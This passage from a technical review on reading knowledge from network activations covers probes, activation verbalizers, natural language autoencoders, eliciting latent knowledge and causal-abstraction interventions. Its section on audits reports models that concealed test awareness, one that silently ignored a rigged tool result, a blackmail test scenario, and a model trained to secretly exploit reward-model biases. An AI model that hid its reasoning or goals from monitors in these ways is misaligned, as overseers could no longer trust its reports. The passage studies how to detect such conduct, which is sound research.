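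Fine-tuning is harder to classify because it changes the algorithm. If a little fine-tuning restores facts that the training examples couldn't have supplied, as in the test for recovery after unlearning, the original weights must have held those facts. By the algorithmic standard, the original network still didn't know them. Hewitt would count them as known, which is the more useful answer for someone deciding whether a model's weights are safe to release. The researcher then has to decide how much fine-tuning to allow, much like choosing a decoder family. One example is enough to establish what "blep" means, but millions could teach the network something entirely new.

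## Human-readable readouts as the decoder

Most of the decoders discussed so far return a label or a number, and a researcher has to decide beforehand what it means. A description in ordinary language can include a property that nobody thought to label. People can also read and check the description, which they need to do before acting on what a network knows.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) reports that in Anthropic's tests, early versions of its language model Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another foreign language. The researchers used a second model to turn the activations into written descriptions, which mentioned Russian long before the answer began, as if the prompt came from a native Russian speaker. This led the researchers to suspect the training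 data, and there they found prompts translated into English but paired with answers left in the original language. A probe could have found the same thing only if someone had already thought to look for it and labeled examples.

### Facts that a model recognizes but doesn't produce

The most familiar human-readable readout is the model's own answer to a question. But a model can give a wrong answer and still have information about the right one. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, therefore define knowledge by how well a scoring method ranks possible answers. Let $A$ be the correct answers to a question $q$, including paraphrases, let $B$ be the plausible wrong ones, and let $S(q,a)$ be the score of answer $a$. The model's knowledge, relative to that scoring method, is the share of correct-incorrect pairs in the right order:

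$$K_q = \frac{1}{|A|\,|B|}\sum_{a \in A}\sum_{b \in B} \mathbb{1}\big[S(q,a) > S(q,b)\big].$$

An external score uses only the model's output probabilities, while an internal score can use its activations. The model has hidden knowledge if some internal score ranks answers better than every external one. The table shows how Gemma 2 9B ranked answers to "Which company produces the Volvo B58?" The Volvo B58 is a bus, but B58 is also the name of a BMW engine.

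| Answer | Correct? | Probability of producing it | Probability of calling it correct when asked | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | no | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | no | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| Volvo Buses | yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Pairs in the right order | | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

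The probe ranks all eight pairs correctly, so by this definition the model has perfect knowledge of the fact. But the probe gives every answer a probability below one half, so as a yes-or-no classifier it would reject them all.

Gekhman and colleagues asked three models roughly 1,700 questions about who a person is married to, who wrote a book, which company makes a product and which label represents a musician. They chose these topics because the answers are hard to guess. For each question, they generated one answer by taking the most likely token at each step and 1,000 more by random sampling. Another language model judged each answer against a reference answer from the database Wikidata. If the reference answer wasn't among the samples, they added it. They compared a linear probe with three external scores: the probability of producing the answer, the same probability adjusted for length,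 and the probability that the model calls the answer correct when asked.

The probe scored highest on average for every model and topic. Its score was on average 40% higher than the best external score, the equivalent of 0.70 instead of 0.50. The lead was 57% for Gemma and only 14% for Llama 3 8B. Asking the model to check an answer was always the best external method, so asking a different question reveals some knowledge that is missing from a model's answers.

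For 56% of the questions, none of the 1,000 samples was correct. But for 9% of all questions, the probe ranked the reference answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it. The next table shows how often each method would choose a correct answer, averaged over the three models.

| Method of choosing an answer | Correct |
|---|---|
| Likeliest token at each step | 21.2% |
| Most probable of the samples | 22.3% |
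| Highest probe score among the samples | 23.7% |
| Highest probe score, with the reference answer added | 32.0% |
| Perfect choice among the samples | 44.3% |

The probe probably didn't supply the facts itself. Gekhman and colleagues trained it on 2,000 questions that didn't overlap with the test questions, and found that 1,000 worked almost as well. The probe learned from the labels how correctness appears in the activations. They also supplied the candidate answers, so the result shows that the activations distinguish a right answer from wrong ones, but doesn't show that the model could recall the right answer unaided.

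The size of the gap is less certain. The definition requires an internal score to beat every external score, but the study tested only three external scores, and unlike the probe, none of those was trained on labels. A fairer comparison would use a classifier trained on the same labels to combine the output probabilities.

The 9% result has a further weakness: the added answer came from a database, while all the other candidates came from the model. In training, the probe's correct examples all matched the database's wording, while the wrong ones were random samples. A probe that had partly learned to recognize database-style names could therefore rank the added answer first because of its style. Adding reference answers from other questions as decoys would test this. The problem doesn't arise when every candidate comes from the model, and in that comparison the probe beat the most probable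 sample by only 1.4 points.

### Asking a second model to read the activations

A verbalizer needs no candidate answers. The simplest method, Patchscopes, inserts an activation into a model's prompt in place of a token and lets the model complete a sentence about the activation. If the model is a copy of the one under study, the method requires no training.

Verbalizers usually work better when they are trained. LatentQA is a dataset of activations paired with questions and answers about them. The answers are known because they follow from an instruction that determined how the model would behave. For example, the model might be instructed to construct a paradox about quantum mechanics, and the verbalizer learns to describe, from the activations, how the assistant engages the user. Verbalizers that answer such questions are called activation oracles. Some researchers first train them to reproduce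 the text that led to an activation, which improves their later answers.

Questions can also distort a verbalizer's answers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained several activation oracles and found that simple rewording of the questions changed their scores by up to 10%. When asked why a model had responded as it did to a request about bypassing electronic locks, one oracle fabricated an explanation about memorable brand names. A question indicates what a plausible answer would look like, so a fluent reply may depend little on the activations.

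### Answers from the verbalizer's own knowledge

In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) tested how much the replies from these methods depend on the activations. They define privileged information as anything one can learn from a model's internal states but not by prompting it. They studied Patchscopes and a verbalizer trained on LatentQA.

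They began with a benchmark from earlier work, made up of questions about facts such as a country's currency or an athlete's sport. The verbalizer received activations from a text that mentioned the country or athlete. As a baseline, the same kind of model received the text itself instead of the activations. With Llama 3.1 8B, the trained verbalizer and the baseline both averaged 64%, and Patchscopes averaged 38%. With Ministral 8B, the baseline averaged 68%, the trained verbalizer 61% and Patchscopes 27%. High scores on this benchmark therefore don't show that a verbalizer extracts anything from activations beyond what is in the text.

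A verbalizer could even succeed by recovering the text from the activations and then answering as an ordinary language model would. To test whether this was feasible, Li and colleagues trained a separate model to reconstruct text from layer 15 activations. A Llama model given the reconstruction and the question also averaged 64%. This fits the earlier results on injectivity, since activations that determine the input can support any answer the input supports.

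Neither result shows that the verbalizers ignored the target's knowledge, because the target and the verbalizer knew the same facts. Li and colleagues therefore invented people and trained the target on their biographies, so that it knew things the verbalizer didn't. In the first version, each person's attributes, such as favorite food and sport, matched the origin their name suggested. The second version shuffled these attributes, and the third used made-up names and attributes. The table gives average accuracy over six attributes with Llama.

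| What the target learned | Trained verbalizer | Patchscopes | Untrained model, text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stereotypical attributes | 33% | 23% | 15% |
| Shuffled attributes | 4% | 12% | 1% |
| Made-up attributes | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The verbalizers did fairly well only when someone could guess the answer from the name. When they received activations from the target model that had learned the shuffled attributes, their answers matched the original stereotypes better than they matched the shuffled attributes.

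Li and colleagues then taught the verbalizer about 200 made-up people. The trained verbalizer was right 24% of the time on average when the target had also learned about these people, and 27% of the time when the target had learned nothing about them. A verbalizer that reported only what the target had learned would have scored zero in the second case.

These experiments show convincingly that a correct answer can come from the verbalizer alone, but they are weaker evidence that verbalizers can't read what a target has learned. A linear probe on the target's activations was right only 25% of the time on the same kind of question, although each attribute had at most ten possible values. The activations may therefore have held little of this information in an accessible form, perhaps because the target retrieves a person's favorite food only when someone asks for it. Li and colleagues suggest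 a better test in which researchers collect inputs on which the target and the verbalizer would give different answers, then check whether the activations change the verbalizer's answer.

### Natural language autoencoders

The tools that produced the descriptions of Russian are natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which Anthropic introduced in May 2026. They need neither questions nor labels about what the activations encode. An NLA consists of a verbalizer and a reconstructor, both of which start as copies of the target model. They train as follows:

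1. Run the target on ordinary text, record the activations $h$ for one token at a chosen layer, and scale them to length 1.
2. Insert $h$ into the verbalizer's prompt in place of a token. The verbalizer writes an explanation $z$ of up to about 500 tokens.
3. Give only $z$ to the reconstructor, which has just the target's layers up to the chosen one. It returns an estimate $\hat h$.
4. Adjust the reconstructor to bring $\hat h$ closer to $h$, and use reinforcement learning to reward the verbalizer for explanations that lead to a smaller error.

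The training objective is to minimize the average squared error, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues convert to the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\|h - \hat h\|^2, \qquad \mathrm{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \bar h\|^2}.$$

Here $\bar h$ is the average of the activations. Always guessing the average gives an FVE of 0, and perfect reconstruction gives 1.

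Without preparation, the verbalizer wrote nonsense, because it had never received a layer's activations as a token. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first had Claude Opus 4.5 read passages and describe what a language model would have to be thinking about at the end of each. Training both halves of the NLA on these descriptions brought the FVE to about 0.3 to 0.4, and reinforcement learning then raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

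The explanations also became more informative. The researchers devised five tests for information they expected the activations to hold, such as a user's occupation inferable from the conversation. Scores rose during training for all three Claude models, though some gains were small, such as from 83% to 86% on a classification test with Opus 4.6. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that a model that could read the whole input would do well on all five tests. The tests therefore can't show that an NLA conveys privileged information, though they are useful for comparing stages of training.

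NLA explanations also contain false claims about the text, and training didn't make these less frequent. For a passage on Korean historical records, an explanation correctly identified the theme but named a source that the passage didn't include. Claims were more often true when they concerned themes rather than details, and when they recurred at several nearby tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore read explanations for repeated themes and look for confirmation elsewhere.

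In one case, Opus 4.6 had to use a calculation tool for a problem whose answer was 491, but researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The NLA's explanations suggested that it had worked out 491 before it called the tool, and a separate method that traces how internal features affect the output supported this.

### What good reconstruction shows

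A low reconstruction error shows that the explanation carries a lot of information about the activations. It doesn't show that the explanation is true. Take any rule $\pi$ that swaps explanations for one another, such as exchanging "the user is a native speaker" and "the user isn't a native speaker" wherever they occur. Let the verbalizer write $\pi(z)$ in place of $z$, and let the reconstructor $R$ undo the swap before reading it. The error is then

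$$\|h - R(\pi^{-1}(\pi(z)))\|^2 = \|h - R(z)\|^2,$$

exactly as before, although every statement about native speakers is now false. The objective therefore gives no reason to prefer words in their usual meaning. What keeps the meanings in place is that both models start with a command of ordinary language, train on sensible descriptions and incur a penalty if the verbalizer drifts too far.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden codes by paraphrasing explanations, shuffling their points and translating them into French. The FVE fell only slightly, so the reconstructor depends little on exact wording. However, these changes keep any false claims in the explanation. If the verbalizer named the same king whenever a passage concerned his dynasty, the reconstructor could learn to treat his name as a sign of the dynasty, and a French translation would work just as well. Deleting claims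 is a more direct test. Removing true claims hurt reconstruction more than removing false ones, but the difference was too noisy to use for judging individual claims.

An explanation could also allow good reconstruction by quoting the input. The reconstructor has the target's own early layers, so it could in principle recompute the activations from a copy of the input, without any account of what they mean. NLAs do sometimes quote the text, so the concern Li and colleagues raised about recovered text still applies in part, although many inputs are longer than the explanations and can't be quoted in full.

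An explanation can also have a high FVE and still omit important information. For example, a passage's topic might account for 99% of the variance in the activations, and whether the model treats the passage as a test might account for the other 1%. An explanation that gives only the topic could then reach an FVE of 0.99 while leaving out what a safety researcher most wants to know. In practice, NLAs leave between 20% and 40% of the variance unexplained. FVE is also a poor way to compare models, since the NLA for Opus 4.6 had the lowest FVE of the three but did best on four of the five tests.

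### Use in audits and monitoring

The most consequential use of NLAs so far has been to look for signs that a model treats a safety test as a test without saying so. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a shorter account of the research, reports such signs in 16% of transcripts from a test of destructive coding and on 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark. The rate was below 1% in real conversations that users had agreed to share.

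To get these figures, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took explanations at 50 random tokens of each response and counted the transcript if any of the 50 suggested awareness of a test. Rewriting prompts to look more realistic lowered the measured rate or left it unchanged. The rate also changed as expected when they added or subtracted a direction in the activations associated with being tested.

This is good evidence that the activations carry information about whether a prompt looks like a test. It's weaker evidence that the target had concluded that it was being tested. One explanation that counted as awareness described a problem as fitting the format of SWE-bench. If the activations represent the format and the verbalizer knows the benchmark, the verbalizer could make the connection itself. More realistic prompts would make the connection harder for the verbalizer to make, too. Fraser-Taliente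 and colleagues think this kind of inference is less likely here than when the model is asked a follow-up question, because the verbalizer gets the activations for only one token. The method can also miss awareness. In a test where the model could blackmail an engineer, the model said openly in some responses that the scenario seemed artificial, but explanations of tokens right beside those remarks didn't mention it.

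Anthropic also tested whether NLAs help to uncover a hidden motive. Researchers had trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 on fictional documents about the biases of reward models, which score responses during training, and then taught it to exploit those biases secretly, for example by putting chocolate in recipes. Automated auditors with an NLA found the motive in 12% to 15% of attempts without access to the training data, compared with under 3% for auditors with other tools. The NLA never trained on the fictional documents, but it started as a copy of the altered model, so its weights already contained what that model had learned from them. This isn't a problem for an auditor, since the knowledge came from the model under investigation, but it means the result doesn't establish what any one set of activations contained. An NLA that started from the unaltered Haiku would be a useful control.

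By December 2026 Anthropic was using tools that translate activations into text as one safeguard among several. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that the company's interpretability team has shifted from trying to explain networks completely to safety research that could be useful within about 18 months, partly because newer models can do more without writing out their reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2, for instance, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way. The translation tools now form the basis of monitors that Anthropic runs in production, but the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defense. That seems a sensible degree of trust, since a monitor can help choose which transcripts to investigate even if many of its specific claims are wrong.

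### Translating the network or simulating a person

A fluent verbalizer that never contradicted the input could still be reporting what a reader would believe about it. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates this problem with an imaginary security system that protects a diamond. A network predicts what a camera will show after each possible plan, and the system chooses plans whose predicted video looks good. Some plans might let a thief take the diamond while the camera still shows it. To predict that video correctly, the network must somehow represent the tampering, so it seems to know that the diamond is gone.

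Christiano and colleagues want to train a reporter, a decoder that uses the network's activations to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. People can label only the cases that they understand. Two very different reporters would fit those labels perfectly:

- The direct translator finds where the network represents the diamond's location and puts that into human terms.
- The human simulator takes the plan and the predicted video and works out what a person would conclude from them.

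The direct translator and the human simulator disagree only when the video would fool a person, which is when an honest answer matters most. If the labels contain mistakes, the human simulator fits the training data better than the direct translator because it reproduces those mistakes.

Li and colleagues' experiments with invented people showed a similar split. When the verbalizers gave stereotypical answers about people whose attributes were shuffled, they reported what someone would guess from the name, not what the target had learned. NLAs also begin training by imitating a simulator, since Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the first descriptions from the text alone. The later training is more promising because it rewards explanations that match the activations, whether or not anyone would have guessed them. But the reward is small for facts that account for little of the variance in the activations.

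One proposal is to penalize the reporter's complexity or the computation it uses. The network has already computed what happened to the diamond, so a direct translator can reuse that result, while a human simulator must reproduce a person's reasoning from the video. The penalty favors the direct translator if it is simpler or uses less computation.

A small example shows why this can fail. Let $z$ be 1 if the network represents the diamond as present, and let $v$ be 1 if the predicted video shows it. Suppose that the activations are $(sz, v)$, where $s$ is the scale at which the network stores $z$. A linear reporter computes $w_1sz + w_2v$ and answers "present" if the result is above one half. In every training case $z = v$, so any weights with $w_1s + w_2 = 1$ fit perfectly. Penalizing $w_1^2 + w_2^2$ as a measure of complexity then selects

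$$w_1 = \frac{s}{1+s^2}, \qquad w_2 = \frac{1}{1+s^2}.$$

When a thief has taken the diamond but the video still shows it, $z = 0$ and $v = 1$, and the reporter's score is $1/(1+s^2)$. If $s = 2$, the score is 0.2 and the reporter correctly answers that the diamond is gone. If $s = \tfrac12$, the score is 0.8 and it answers that the diamond is present. The network represents the theft equally well in both cases, but the penalty gives more weight to whichever signal is easier to read.

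Penalizing computation has a related weakness. As a network becomes more sophisticated, its concepts may become harder to express in human terms, so translating them can take more computation. The computation needed to simulate a person depends on how people reason, and it needn't increase with the network's sophistication. For a complicated enough network, simulation could therefore take less computation than translation. Christiano and colleagues conclude that penalizing computation gives direct translation a real advantage but doesn't solve the problem by itself.

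Another idea is to reward reporters whose answers vary with the network's internal state, since a human simulator ignores most of it. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describe how a reporter could earn this reward without translating the internal state. The reporter could use the state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the situations that a person would consider consistent with the video.

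Christiano and colleagues list signs of knowledge without defining it formally. One sign is that some feature of the network's computation tracks the fact, which helps the network do better at its task. In the diamond example, that feature is $z$. Changing $z$ without changing the predicted video would change the direct translator's answer but not the human simulator's.

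## Whether intervention experiments can choose the decoder family

The choice of decoder would matter less if researchers could directly test claims about what a network knows. If a network uses a fact, changing the activations that hold the fact should change the output in the way the fact implies. Amnesic probing removes information from the activations and measures how much the network's performance drops. In a more demanding experiment, researchers replace one value with another and predict the exact answer the network should then give.

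### Swapping a value between two runs

Psychologists test abstract reasoning with a task about four objects. The question is whether the first two are related in the same way as the last two, where the possible relations are "same" and "different":

$$y = \big[(x_1 = x_2) = (x_3 = x_4)\big].$$

The square brackets mean 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 if it's false, so the answer is 1 when both pairs match or neither does. Chimpanzees and two-year-old children can do this task if they have symbols to help them. The obvious algorithm computes $L = [x_1 = x_2]$ and $R = [x_3 = x_4]$, then checks whether $L$ equals $R$.

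Researchers use an interchange intervention to test whether a network uses this algorithm. They run the network on two inputs, a base and a source, and copy the activations that supposedly hold $L$ from the source run into the base run.

| Run | First pair | Second pair | $L$ | $R$ | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | circle, circle | star, square | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Source | star, circle | square, square | 0 | 1 | 0 |
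| Base with $L$ from source | | | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The correct answer for both inputs is 0, but a network that uses the algorithm should answer 1 after the swap. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if the two agree under every corresponding intervention.

Geiger and colleagues describe a hand-built network in which the swap is easy. Two of its first-layer units compute $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1)$. Both are zero exactly when the first two objects match, so copying these two units copies $L$. Trained networks are rarely so tidy, because they spread each variable over many units that also hold other variables. Researchers therefore use an alignment map $\phi$, an invertible function that rewrites the activations as a new list of numbers. They choose a set $S$ of those numbers to stand for $L$, swap them, and convert the result back:

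$$h' = \phi^{-1}\big(\phi(h_{\text{source}})_S,\; \phi(h_{\text{base}})_{\text{rest}}\big).$$

*Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) describes distributed alignment search (DAS) as a gradient-based search over linear subspaces. DAS finds the map by keeping the network's weights fixed and using gradient descent to adjust a rotation $\phi$ until the altered network gives the answers that the algorithm predicts. The score is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of new swaps on which the network and the algorithm agree. In a network trained on the four-object task, DAS found $L$ and $R$ after a rotation, although researchers had failed to find them in sets of individual units.

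This experiment still requires a choice of decoder family, because reading $L$ from $\phi(h)$ is decoding, and using a rotation makes the decoder linear. Unlike a probe, the alignment map also has an inverse that writes new activations into the network. A map that is too powerful can therefore supply the answer both when it reads $L$ and when its inverse writes the new activations.

### Any algorithm can fit any network

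A small circuit that Geiger and colleagues discuss shows how this happens. The circuit computes $L$, separately computes the final answer $y$ from all four objects, and then outputs $y$. It never uses $L$ to produce the output. Now take the nonlinear map

$$\phi(L, y) = (L,\; [L = y]).$$

The second number equals $R$, because $y$ is 1 exactly when $L$ and $R$ agree. For the base in the table, $L = 1$ and $y = 0$, so the map gives $(1, 0)$. Replacing the first number with the source's 0 gives $(0, 0)$, which the inverse map converts to $L = 0$ and $y = 1$. The circuit then outputs 1, as the algorithm predicts, and the same procedure works for every pair of inputs. But the inverse map computed the new answer, and the circuit only passed it to the output. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) makes the related point that agreement under interventions doesn't show where a system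 represents each variable.

No linear map can do this for every pair. Changing $L$ from 0 to 1 while keeping $R$ fixed has to raise $y$ if $y$ was 0 and lower it if $y$ was 1. When the source and base have the same $y$, a linear map shifts $y$ by the same amount in both cases.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove a far more general result. If $\phi$ can be any invertible function, then any algorithm for a task aligns perfectly with any network that solves the task. The theorem has five assumptions:

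- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- Different inputs produce different activations at every layer.
- At every layer, for each possible answer, there are activations that would make it the network's clear first choice.
- The network has enough layers and units to give each of the algorithm's variables its own unit, in the right order, with at least one unit to spare in each layer.
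- The network solves the task.

The proof constructs the map in three steps.

1. There are only countably many inputs, but uncountably many real numbers. The map can therefore give every activation vector that occurs naturally its own number in every coordinate. Each coordinate then identifies the whole input, so it determines any variable that the algorithm computes from that input.
2. Swapping coordinates between two inputs produces a combination that never occurs naturally. This combination still determines the value of every variable, and so the answer that the algorithm predicts.
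3. The inverse map sends the combination to activations that make the network give this answer. By the third assumption such activations exist, and because the network is continuous there are uncountably many of them. Every combination can therefore have its own, which keeps the map invertible.

The result is a lookup table with an entry for every input and every swap. It is like the unrestricted decoder that contains an atlas, except that it can also write its answers into the network.

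Sutter and colleagues call the resulting problem the nonlinear representation dilemma. Researchers who allow only linear maps may miss variables that a network stores nonlinearly. If they also allow nonlinear maps, they have no principled way to decide how much complexity a better score justifies.

### Trained maps on untrained networks

A lookup table used in a proof may be impossible to train, so Sutter and colleagues tried three options on real networks: no map, linear maps, and RevNets, which are neural networks that can run in reverse.

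Their first network had three layers of 16 units and was over 99% accurate on the four-object task. Its inputs were continuous, so strictly speaking the theorem doesn't cover it. With linear maps, the scores for algorithms that use $L$ fell substantially at the third layer, as if the network no longer kept $L$ in a usable form there. With RevNets, the scores were nearly perfect at every layer, so the apparent difference between layers depended on the family of maps. On a network with random weights, the most complex RevNet still scored over 80%, compared with about 50% for guessing.

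The second task was to identify an indirect object. After a sentence introduces Juana and Kristi, "Kristi gave it to" should continue with "Juana". The algorithm has one variable, which records whether the giver was named first or second, and it answers with the other person's name. Sutter and colleagues tested this algorithm on language models from the Pythia family with 31 million to 410 million parameters. RevNets scored 100% on untrained models of every size. The largest model began to learn the task only around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer RevNet aligned the algorithm with it almost perfectly at every step. The scores of linear maps stayed much closer to the model's own performance.

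These untrained networks can't do the tasks, so they don't meet the theorem's fifth assumption, and by the strict definition the algorithms aren't causal abstractions of them. When the base and source inputs are identical, the swap changes nothing, whatever the map, so the score equals the network's ordinary accuracy. When the inputs differ, a flexible map can find activations that happen to produce the right answer. Sutter and colleagues noticed that even linear maps sometimes scored higher than the network's own accuracy, and they suggest that a map may also learn the task. Including some pairs with identical inputs, and reporting them separately, would be a simple safeguard.

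That safeguard doesn't help when a network solves the task by a different algorithm. Sutter and colleagues tested this case with a task on six objects. The answer is 1 if $x_3 = x_4$ and either $x_1 = x_2$ or $x_5 = x_6$ (or both). One algorithm checks $x_3 = x_4$ separately from the other two comparisons. Another checks whether $x_3 = x_4$ and $x_1 = x_2$ both hold, and whether $x_3 = x_4$ and $x_5 = x_6$ both hold, then returns 1 if either check succeeds. The algorithms always give the same answer, but their intermediate variables differ.

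Sutter and colleagues trained two networks, each to use a different algorithm, with each variable in its own set of 12 units in the second layer. With linear maps, each network matched the algorithm it had learned almost perfectly, but matched the other algorithm only about 75% of the time in one case and 65% in the other. With RevNets, these differences almost disappeared. This is good evidence that RevNets are too permissive, because with them a network also matched an algorithm it hadn't learned to use. It's weaker evidence for linear maps, because the training had put the variables in separate units, where they are easy to find with a linear map.

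The complexity of the map did carry some information. As the largest Pythia model trained, RevNets with only one or two layers eventually aligned with it perfectly, while the untrained model needed larger RevNets. A researcher could report the simplest map that works, much as *Pareto Probing* plots a probe's accuracy against its complexity. That would be more informative than a single score, but the result would again depend on how one measures complexity. Sutter and colleagues say their results incline them toward linear representations in this task, but they can't justify this formally.

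### Testing on new cases

Sutter and colleagues suggest generalization as a possible solution. The map in their proof is an extreme form of overfitting, and the theorem doesn't imply that a map trained on some inputs will work on others.

Ordinary held-out data was too easy a test. The perfect scores on untrained language models came from testing on new sentences, but the names in them had also appeared in training. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, even complex maps failed on the untrained 410-million-parameter model. RevNets still scored 100% on the trained model, and linear maps did reasonably well.

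A likely explanation is that an untrained network has no general way to output a name from the prompt. The map has to learn which activations happen to produce "Juana", and this doesn't help with names that weren't in the map's training data. The trained network can already copy names, so the map only needs to change which person's name the network copies.

Testing on new names therefore revealed a spurious alignment that testing on new sentences had not. But it didn't settle whether to use linear maps or RevNets for the trained model. Both generalized to the new names, and the RevNets scored higher while the linear maps were simpler.

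Failure to find a map is harder to interpret. Sutter and colleagues checked five separately trained copies of the largest model. One copy could do the task, but the RevNet found no good alignment for it, and they suspect that they hadn't trained the map well enough. On an untrained model with 31 million parameters, the map's training loss stayed flat for about 2,000 steps and then dropped suddenly. If they had stopped during the flat stretch, they would have reported that no alignment existed.

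### The alignment that training didn't find

The most interesting failure was a third algorithm for the four-object task, which stores a copy of the first object, $x_1$, and does all the comparisons in one final step. It scored about 50% with every family of maps, even though the theorem suggests that a perfect nonlinear map should exist.

Sutter and colleagues found that the RevNet never scored above 55% even on its own training set of 1.28 million examples, so the problem wasn't only poor generalization. When trained on just 1,000 examples, it scored over 99% on them. No two of the 1.28 million inputs they checked had the same activations, so the network still seemed to distinguish different values of $x_1$. However, inputs with the same $L$ and $R$ could produce very similar activations. At the third layer, the closest such pair was about 0.0003 apart on average across repeated samples,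 while the closest pair with different values was about 0.015 apart. They conclude that the information about $x_1$ is there but the RevNet is too small to use it.

Geiger and colleagues put more weight on the difficulty itself. They think the theorem's maps look gerrymandered, and that the failed search shows how hard such maps can be to find, even for researchers who know they exist. They describe the failure in rather general terms, even though RevNets easily learned maps for the other two algorithms and learned perfect ones in untrained language models.

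The two readings are compatible, since a larger RevNet might learn a map that is too complex for a smaller one. But if the RevNet was too small, its failure isn't evidence about which algorithm the network uses, whereas if the difficulty shows that the map is not part of the network's own computation, the failure is evidence against the algorithm. Rejecting the algorithm may well be right here, because keeping $x_1$ in an accessible form would do little to help a network that learns to compare objects. In general, though, whether a RevNet can learn a map is unreliable evidence, since RevNets scored over 80% for an equality algorithm on a network with random weights.

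### Prediction and purpose

Geiger and colleagues treat the theorem as a stronger version of the argument that a waterfall can run a chess program. Some philosophers had hoped to block such arguments by requiring the parts of a physical system to affect one another as the parts of the computation do. The theorem's alignments meet that requirement, at least if the maps can be arbitrarily complicated.

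Geiger and colleagues accept those alignments as a minimal form of implementation. A perfect alignment gives real control because, for any change to the algorithm's variables, it specifies activations that produce the predicted result. They think it would be hard to demand more from a causal explanation that covers only one network's behavior on one fixed list of inputs.

Researchers nearly always also want to use a small sample of behavior to predict what the network will do on other inputs, or after further training. The task itself may also be vague. If a child does the four-object task with shapes and faces by using the algorithm with $L$ and $R$, we would expect the child to succeed with arrows pointing up and down too, provided the child can tell the arrows apart. Geiger and colleagues argue that an alignment supports such predictions only if it uses states native to how the system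 works. Otherwise there's little reason to expect a new input to put the right value in the right place.

On this view, the family of allowed maps depends on what the explanation is for, and may differ between brains and artificial networks or between tasks. Geiger and colleagues note that neuroscientists disagree about linear maps. Anna Ivanova and others suggested in 2022 that linear maps may be unnecessarily restrictive, while some later work suggests that arbitrary linear maps are too permissive.

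Stating a decoder's purpose makes the choice of family less arbitrary. An engineer who only wants to steer a network can use any map that reliably produces the desired change, even if the network never uses the decoded variable. Someone who wants to predict mistakes on new inputs needs a map that follows the network's own processing. But the purpose alone doesn't determine the family, because two researchers who both want predictions could still favor different ones. Some papers fix the family by definition. For example, *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) includes linear maps of limited size in its definition of a representation.

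### Linear maps that generalize but mislead

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that a linear map isn't necessarily safe just because it works on new inputs. The map can connect a direction that distinguishes two kinds of input to an unrelated direction that changes the output.

Their most worrying example is two-digit addition in Llama 3.1 8B. A natural algorithm adds the ones digits, adds the tens digits, and carries a one if the ones digits add up to 10 or more. The sum 27 + 64 = 91 involves a carry and 18 + 11 = 29 doesn't. Copying the carry value from the second problem into the first should therefore turn 91 into 81.

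In a simplified version, let $c$ be 1 if the problem involves a carry and 0 if not. Let $s$ be an activation that raises the answer by 10 for every unit it increases, and suppose the later layers read $s$ and ignore $c$. Take the linear map

$$\phi(c, s) = (c,\; s - c).$$

Swapping the first number and converting back gives

$$s' = s_{\text{base}} + c_{\text{source}} - c_{\text{base}}.$$

If the base has a carry and the source doesn't, $s$ falls by 1 and the answer falls by 10. The swap works for every pair of problems, including new ones, although the network never uses $c$. If the map's second number is $s - kc$ instead, the same swap changes the answer by $10k$, so one could just as easily use the method to "find" a variable that carries some other amount.

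Rotations are less prone to this. If the base and the source have the same $s$, a rotation that swaps one coordinate can turn a one-unit difference in $c$ into a change of at most half a unit in $s$. The paper proves that rotations can still produce such spurious features, but under stricter conditions.

Rotations had failed to locate the carry in Llama, but Sutter and colleagues succeeded with a slightly larger family, which rotates the activations and then applies any invertible linear map to two of the resulting coordinates. The swaps worked on held-out problems, most reliably at layer 20. At that layer, one direction separated problems with a carry from those without, while moving the activations along a perpendicular direction raised or lowered the answer by 10. In a different model that really did use the variable being tested, the grammatical number of a subject, the direction that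 separated the cases aligned with the one that changed the output.

Two further results suggest the model doesn't use the feature found with the map. Deleting both directions lowered accuracy on addition only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while deleting two random directions left it at 99.1% on average. The same kind of map could also make the carry direction change the answer by amounts other than 10, as in the simplified version. The small drop in accuracy isn't conclusive, because networks can compensate for deleted parts, as the paper notes. It also doesn't show that Llama has no carry variable, since the model could store one nonlinearly.

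In a second example, the paper made the gender of a sentence's subject control whether the model Pythia-1B preferred a singular or plural verb. English has no such rule, and the model doesn't normally prefer a plural verb after "the woman". A test with identical base and source inputs would therefore expose this alignment, but not the one for addition, because Llama already gets the sums right.

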